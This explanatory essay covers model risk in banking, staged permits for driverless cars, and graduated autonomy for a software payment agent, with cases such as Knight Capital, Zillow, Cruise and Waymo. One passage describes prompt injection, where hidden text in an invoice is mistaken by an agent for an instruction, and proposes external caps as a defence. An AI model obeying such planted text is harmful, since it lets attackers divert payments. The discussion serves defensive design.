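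The approval figure is based on the assumption that the bank loses half of each loan that defaults. At the corrected default rate of 3.6%, about 518 of the 14,400 loans would default, and the bank would lose $7,500 on each. If the head of lending had seen only the original prediction of 3%, she or he would have expected a loss of about $3.2 million.

The monitoring limit is just under 31 early missed payments a month, three standard deviations above the normal 18 (1.5% of loans). In the month the alarm goes off, 5.7% of the 300 borrowers from the dealer website missed a payment, compared with 1.9% of the other 900. The 1.9% rate is close to normal for a group of that size, so the bank can keep using the model for borrowers from other sources while it finds out why the website's customers are different.

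The bank also uses the credit model's scores in a second model, which estimates how much money to set aside for bad loans. If the scores are too optimistic, the bank both lends too much and reserves too little. Separate validations of the two models could easily miss this, especially if the reserve model's reviewers assume the scores are correct.

### The applicants a bank refuses

The outcomes analysis in the example covers only people who got a loan. The bank refuses 9,600 applicants a year and never learns whether they would have repaid one. The same kind of verification bias arises when reviewers examine only the AI systems that screening has flagged.

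The missing outcomes can distort the model itself. Suppose 1,000 people with a past bankruptcy apply, and loan officers approve the 100 who seem most reliable in an interview. Five of those 100 default. If the bank had lent to all 1,000, 200 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans predicts a 5% default rate for applicants with a past bankruptcy, because the data do not contain whatever the officers noticed. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model, it may approve all 1,000 and get 200 defaults when it expected 50.

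A normal validation would not reveal this problem, because the test data also contain only loans that officers approved. The model's prediction of 5% would match the records.

Because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, it also has no record of the good borrowers it refused. It records an error only when it lends to someone who defaults and loses money. A model can therefore appear to improve just by refusing more people, because the default rate among the remaining borrowers falls.

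The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. Suppose the bank earns $1,200 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $7,500 on one that defaults. Lending breaks even when the chance of default is 1,200 / (1,200 + 7,500), or about 14%. If the bank approves 300 people it would have refused and 60 of them default, the default rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The whole range is above 14%, so refusing these applicants was, on average, right for the bank's profits. If only 30 had defaulted, the range would be roughly 7% to 13%, which would show that the bank was turning away profitable customers.

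With 60 defaults, the experiment would cost the bank $162,000 ($450,000 in losses minus $288,000 earned on the other 240 loans). That is a small amount compared with the $216 million of lending the model controls each year. The harm to borrowers is a more serious objection, because someone who defaults may lose the car and have trouble getting credit for years. The bank can reduce this harm by choosing applicants just below the cut-off and offering smaller loans. But it would then learn little about people far below the cut-off, and because smaller loans may be easier to repay, the results may understate the risk of full-size loans. The bank should also exclude anyone who clearly cannot afford the payments.

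Other remedies are cheaper but weaker:

- **Credit records from other lenders.** Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and the bank can check whether they repaid. But they may have got different terms, and the other lender may have chosen the most reliable of them.
- **Differences between loan officers.** If officers receive applications at random, the lenient ones approve some people whom the strict ones would have refused. Their records show how such people repay, but say nothing about applicants whom every officer refuses.
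- **Statistical estimates.** Analysts can assume that refused applicants would behave like approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. In the bankruptcy example that assumption is false, so the estimate would repeat the model's mistake.
- **A range of assumptions.** Analysts can calculate the results for several possible default rates among refused applicants. This adds no information, but it shows whether a decision depends on the unknown rate.

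Payment systems have a similar gap. Suppose a fraud model blocks 2,000 payments in a week. Customers confirm that 500 were genuine and 300 were fraudulent, but don't respond about the other 1,200. The share of blocked payments that were fraudulent could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Calling a random 100 of the customers who didn't respond would narrow the range considerably, if most of them answered. The bank could also let a random sample of low-value suspicious payments through. It should not do this with large instant payments, because it may be unable to recover the money.

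### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated system for sending orders to the market malfunctioned, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order that fined the company $12 million.

Knight had written new code so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting that day. The code reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the system. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. When orders with that setting reached that server, they activated the old function.

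The old function split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the large order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested the old function, so the server kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes.

Staff made the problem worse during the incident by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to start using the old function too.

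Knight did not compare the code on all eight servers before trading began, which was the most obvious missing check. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. It also lacked an automatic limit that would have stopped the trading. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the controls on new orders. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

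The failure was in the system as deployed. The new code worked where Knight had installed it, so better validation of that code would probably not have helped. The system also made no predictions, so a bank with a similar order system today could reasonably conclude that it is not a "model" under the US guidance of April 2026. The same system would get more attention under the UK approach, or under the OCC's emphasis on what a system has the power to do.

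We cannot tell from the SEC's order which check would have been enough. A second technician might also have overlooked the eighth server, although an automatic position limit would very likely have reduced the loss. We also do not know how many other firms had the same gaps in 2012 and escaped a similar loss by luck. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

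### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow used an algorithm to help price the homes it bought, repaired and resold. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

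A pricing model can be fairly accurate for individual homes and still cause such a loss. Suppose each of the 9,680 homes costs $400,000 and the typical error is 5%, or $20,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total error is about $2 million. If every estimate is 5% too high because the market has turned, the loss is $194 million. A validation that reports only the average size of the error would give 5% in both cases.

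Sellers' choices add another bias. Suppose Zillow offers $20,000 too much for one home and $20,000 too little for another. Its average error is zero, but only the first owner is likely to accept. The company would therefore have needed to test the model on the homes it bought, as well as on all homes. A lender has the reverse problem, since it sees outcomes for the applicants it approved and needs to know about those it rejected.

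The missing check may have been a limit that slowed purchases when forecasts became unreliable or unsold homes accumulated. In October, Zillow did stop signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, but it cited a backlog of repairs. By then it had bought more than three times as many homes in a quarter as it had sold.

The cause is harder to establish than at Knight. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had added to the algorithm's offers to buy more homes. If they are right, the managers' changes may have done more harm than the model's errors, and validating the model alone would have missed the problem. Zillow's rival Opendoor kept buying homes that autumn, which suggests the market did not force Zillow to close the business, though Opendoor lost more than $1 billion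 in 2022.

Outsiders know this much about Knight because the SEC investigated and published its findings. In *9 seconds*, a blog post about a failure involving an AI agent, mhsu2112 proposes independent accident reporting for AI, modeled on US air-crash investigations. Such reporting would be useful in a case like Zillow's, where the public has the company's explanation and its opponents' allegations but no neutral account of how the algorithm and the managers arrived at the offers.

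### Whether flexible guidance weakens oversight

The US agencies say that lighter guidance lets banks concentrate on the models that matter. The OCC (2026) presented the April changes as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. This could save banks a lot of time. Suppose a bank has 500 models, 400 of them immaterial, and spends two person-weeks a year reviewing each immaterial one. Those reviews take 800 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 17 people, who could instead examine the other 100 models more thoroughly.

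The agencies have also limited what examiners can criticise. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that new standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. There is a good argument for this, since a bank can fully document a bad model.

A weak process is often the only visible sign of trouble before a loss. On 31 July 2012, the day before its trading loss, an examiner at Knight could have found three process faults that had not yet cost the company any money: no procedure required a second technician, an old function remained in the system, and the position limit was not connected to anything.

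Critics also object that SR 26-2 leaves a gap around newer systems. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that it leaves open who governs AI agents, and asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework, but the framework sets no expectations for banks. In April the agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

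The legal change is smaller than it looks. A 2021 rule, reposted by CustomsMobile, already prevented OCC examiners from formally criticising a bank just for departing from guidance, although they may use guidance to illustrate sound practice. SR 11-7 was therefore not binding in its last years either. The content has changed, though. The yearly review is gone, fewer tools count as models, and the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on whether a separate department carries it out. A bank's own reviewers can no longer cite an annual review in the guidance when a manager wants to skip one.

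State supervisors may fill part of the gap. They oversee about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. But most of these banks are small, so they account for a much smaller share of the country's lending.

Letting banks classify their own models works best when the bank bears the losses from its mistakes. A bank that underestimates defaults loses money, so it has a reason to correct the model even if no examiner asks. The incentive is much weaker for a wrongful refusal, because the applicant bears most of the harm and the bank never learns how much profit it missed. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and materiality depends on the bank's exposure and purpose. A model for a small loan program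 could therefore be immaterial to a large bank and still determine whether thousands of people can get a car. EU law classifies the same model as high-risk regardless of the program's size.

In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance (*Model Risk Management*, OCC, 2026). Laws against discrimination in lending still apply, but they do not protect an applicant who is turned down because a model made an ordinary error.

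Incentives can also fail when many banks make the same mistake. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, from corporate bonds to complex securities based on mortgages. If several banks classify similar credit models as immaterial, each may be right about its own exposure while nobody notices that they all depend on the same supplier or data.

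SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, so its effect on losses is not yet known. Supervisors could gather evidence now by asking each large bank how many models it has reclassified as immaterial since April 2026. They could then fully validate a random sample of those models. For credit models, they should count the people affected as well as the dollars.

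## Widening the autonomy of vehicles and software agents in steps

A bank that tries a new credit model on a few hundred small loans limits what an undiscovered fault can cost. A regulator or company can introduce driverless cars and software agents in the same way, by letting the system do a little on its own, collecting evidence, and then widening or narrowing what it may do.

### California's three permits

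California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing an autonomous car with a driver, testing it without one, and offering it to the public. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The table covers passenger cars that need no driver and follows the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. An "immobilisation" is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away.

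| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | A trained test driver who can take over at once | Nobody at the wheel, and no paying passengers | Members of the public, who may pay |
| Miles needed first | None on public roads, but tests in controlled conditions | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 without a driver |
| Other evidence | A safety case | A safety case, and the past year's failures, crashes and hard braking | A safety case, and the past year's crashes, hard braking and immobilisations |
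| Regular reports, besides crashes | Monthly, on failures that made the driver take over | Monthly, on immobilisations | Quarterly, on miles and immobilisations |
| Permit lasts | Two years | Two years | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

A company must drive 100,000 test miles before it can sell driverless rides. Makers of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each stage, although they can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states.

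The company must drive its test miles throughout the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions it designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. After deployment, it must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
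- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

Each application requires an updated safety case and, for most passenger cars, 25,000 miles of testing. New driving software does not require an application if the car still drives in the same conditions, so a company can replace much of what the DMV reviewed.

The DMV can also move a company back down by cutting the number of cars, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again. It can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information or if its cars pose an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is likely to suffer a severe injury before an investigation could finish. To get the permit back, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

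Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and companies must pass the order on to their cars within two minutes.

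The rules are much less exact about how safe the system must be. The DMV must be satisfied that it poses no "unreasonable risk", but sets no maximum rate of crashes or failures. The required mileage is too low to show that a car will rarely injure anyone. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, estimates that human drivers in the cities it serves have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car has an 83% chance of completing the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance. The miles do expose frequent faults, such as stopping in traffic for no reason, but the company needs other evidence to show that injuries will be rare.

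### UN and British rules

Britain set a clearer standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform and creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

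UN rules rely more on the manufacturer. Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, requires manufacturers to show an approval authority how they manage safety during development and use. They must then watch for incidents on the road and report critical ones. By early 2026 UN negotiators had drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case and report on performance in use.

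All three systems depend heavily on data from companies. California adds police notices and Britain adds its own inspectors, so both might learn about a problem that a company has missed or would rather not report.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or *r* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3 (the rule of three). The cars would therefore have to travel 3/*r*, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per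 hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. One with half their death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it would have a 74% chance. Many cars that are safer than human drivers will therefore fail the test.

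The calculation also assumes that every vehicle in the fleet drives the same way throughout. Companies update their software many times over such a distance, so the early miles are weaker evidence of how the latest version drives.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence much sooner. The table applies the same formula to Waymo's estimates for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that would show a rate no worse |
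|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 (deaths, national) | 275 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A car could avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones. Its rate of minor crashes is a good guide to its risk of fatal ones only if similar faults cause both.

Companies and regulators also use *leading indicators*, measures that should reveal danger before anyone is hurt. California collects data on hard braking, immobilisations and failures of the driving system. During testing with a driver, companies must report every takeover in response to a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This rule is sensible because the simulation may make the same mistakes as the car. Hard braking is more difficult to interpret because it may be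 the right response to a child running into the road, so a company that tried to reduce it could make its cars more dangerous.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

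| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" row, it also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. This second adjustment favours Waymo, but removing it would only reduce the difference from 82% to about 74%.

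The result for serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected. Waymo leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report, so the number could rise. If it doubled to 6, the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so the figure does not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by city mostly because the estimated human crash rates vary. Its cars had similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The estimated human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo's rate was 90% lower in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. An error in estimating the human rate could therefore change the percentage considerably. The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes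 with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the latest figure. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people in new cars with modern driver-assistance features. The 90% figure shows that Waymo's cars are safer for reasons beyond being newer.

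In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an analysis of about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the analysis found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and calls the study independent. Waymo does quote the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but he praises the company there for publishing its data and does not vouch for its results.

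Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the IIHS result looked different in Austin, where Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different amounts of driving, so both could be right. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

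None of these objections seems large enough to explain a difference of 68% to 82%, but they limit where it applies. The comparison doesn't cover freeways, country roads or other companies' cars. It also measures the cars against an average of human drivers that includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car could beat that average and still fall short of Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

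### Cruise and the school buses

Crash rates do not show how quickly a company notices a new fault or whether it tells anyone. Two failures tested this.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

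Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but did not mention it when they met DMV officials that day. The DMV learned of it from another agency and, on 24 October, suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. It left in place the permit for testing with a driver, so Cruise dropped back to the first step. The company recalled 950 cars in November to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

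Cruise's internal monitoring found the problem within hours, but the regulator took three weeks to act because the company did not pass on what it knew. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV receives the full federal crash report and can demand video and sensor data. But companies only have to record the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging came afterwards, so in a similar case officials would still have to know what else to ask for.

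Waymo's cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A bystander filmed one doing this in Atlanta in September 2025, and federal regulators opened an investigation in October. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes by late November. Waymo updated its software in mid-November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. The Austin school district reported further violations after the update.

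Outsiders produced the evidence that made this problem public. Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed it, because the cars had not hit any children. A better monitoring plan would have counted every encounter with a stopped school bus and how many the cars handled correctly. The same count after the update would have shown whether it worked.

### Risk tiers for software agents

Permissions limit which programs and accounts a software agent can use, much as a vehicle can be limited to certain roads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes scoring agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table shows five of them.

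| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person watches and can intervene | Nobody supervises in real time |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public |
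| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible, or sets off other effects |

An agent goes in the top tier, where controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring, if it scores 3 on any criterion or is rated fully autonomous on a separate five-level scale. For example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but lands in the top tier because it handles regulated data. This rule prevents low scores from diluting a high one, as can happen in Canada's points system.

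The framework also uses the average score to separate the low and medium tiers, but the average never changes the result, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1 and a single 2 makes it medium-risk. As a result, few agents count as low-risk. Of the seven examples that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the top tier and three are in the middle one, including a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers defend this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one. An organisation with hundreds of agents would still need a way to decide which to review first.

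One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how easy it is to mis-score an agent. They give an agent that executes purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Their own table assigns a 3 to agents that carry out full transactions, which would move this agent from the middle tier to the top one. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and recommend rescoring an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

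In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scale based on how serious a failure would be and whether people could recover from it. They put managing financial accounts in the second-highest of four tiers, below healthcare and critical infrastructure. Nobody has yet shown that either framework's tiers predict which agents cause harm.

### A payment agent in three steps

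A tier determines how carefully to treat an agent, but not when to trust it with more autonomy. Suppose a company pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month, 600 of them for $200 or less, and wants an agent to take over the work. The limits below are illustrative.

| Step | What the agent may do | What moves it up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Prepare payments, with no access to the bank | 600 drafts in a row with the right payee and amount | Repeated errors end the trial |
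| 2. Pay with approval | Send each payment after an employee approves it | 600 small payments in a row that needed no correction | An attempt to pay without approval: back to step 1 |
| 3. Pay small sums alone | Pay existing suppliers up to $200 each and $5,000 a day in total | A new assessment before any higher limit | A payment to the wrong party: back to step 1. Three wrong amounts in a month, or a new version of the model: back to step 2 |

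If 600 payments in a row need no correction, the company can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 0.5% wrong. On 600 small payments a month, that is at most about three errors, which would cost no more than $600. An employee who spends two minutes checking each payment would need 20 hours, which costs $800 at $40 an hour. So even on a pessimistic estimate, it is reasonable to let the agent make small payments alone.

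The same error rate would be unacceptable for the other 400 invoices. If they average $10,000 each, two errors a month could cost $20,000, while checking them all takes about 13 hours. Staff should keep approving those payments, however well the agent handles the small ones.

The company has to count every payment the employee corrects as an error by the agent. If it looked only at the payments that went out, a careful employee's corrections would make a poor agent look perfect, and the company might move the agent to a step where nobody corrects it.

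Error rates from ordinary invoices are also a poor guide to how the agent will handle deliberate attacks. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an invoice contains hidden text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Syed and colleagues describe a test in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent using GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Newer models may resist better, but the company should not rely on that. Software outside the agent can enforce the daily cap and block payments to any supplier whose bank details have changed, so that an attacker who fooled the agent completely could take at most $5,000 in a day.

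As with stopping and restarting a system, demotion should be easier than promotion, so it should happen automatically, while promotion should need the agreement of someone outside the finance team. The error limits also have to allow for bad luck. If the agent gets one small payment in 1,000 wrong, it will make three or more errors in a month only about once in three and a half years. If two errors were enough for demotion, the company would demote it about every eight months for no good reason.

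### How closely people supervise

The safety of the second step depends on the employee who approves the payments. The problems Syed and colleagues list for agents that need a person's consent include approval fatigue and people's tendency to trust whatever a machine proposes.

In February 2026, Anthropic published some of the best evidence on how users widen an agent's autonomy, drawn from people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

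These people may have become careless, or they may have learned to watch the agent's work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. The higher rate of interruptions supports the second explanation but does not settle the question, because the data do not show how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Programmers can also undo most mistakes in code, whereas a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

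The company can test how well its supervision works by planting errors, as a bank can do with its loan officers. Suppose it adds 50 wrong payments to the approval queue over three months, all blocked from being sent, and the employee catches 35. At that rate, an agent that gets 5 payments in 1,000 wrong would still send 1.5 wrong payments per 1,000, even with a person approving each one. An agent that gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong would send fewer wrong payments without any approval.

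An employee who is asked for approval less often may check each request more carefully. When the 600 small payments move to the third step, the time the employee spends checking falls from about 33 hours a month to 13, which leaves time to compare each large invoice with the original order. The company can repeat the planted-error test a few months later to see whether the employee now catches more than 35 of the 50 errors.
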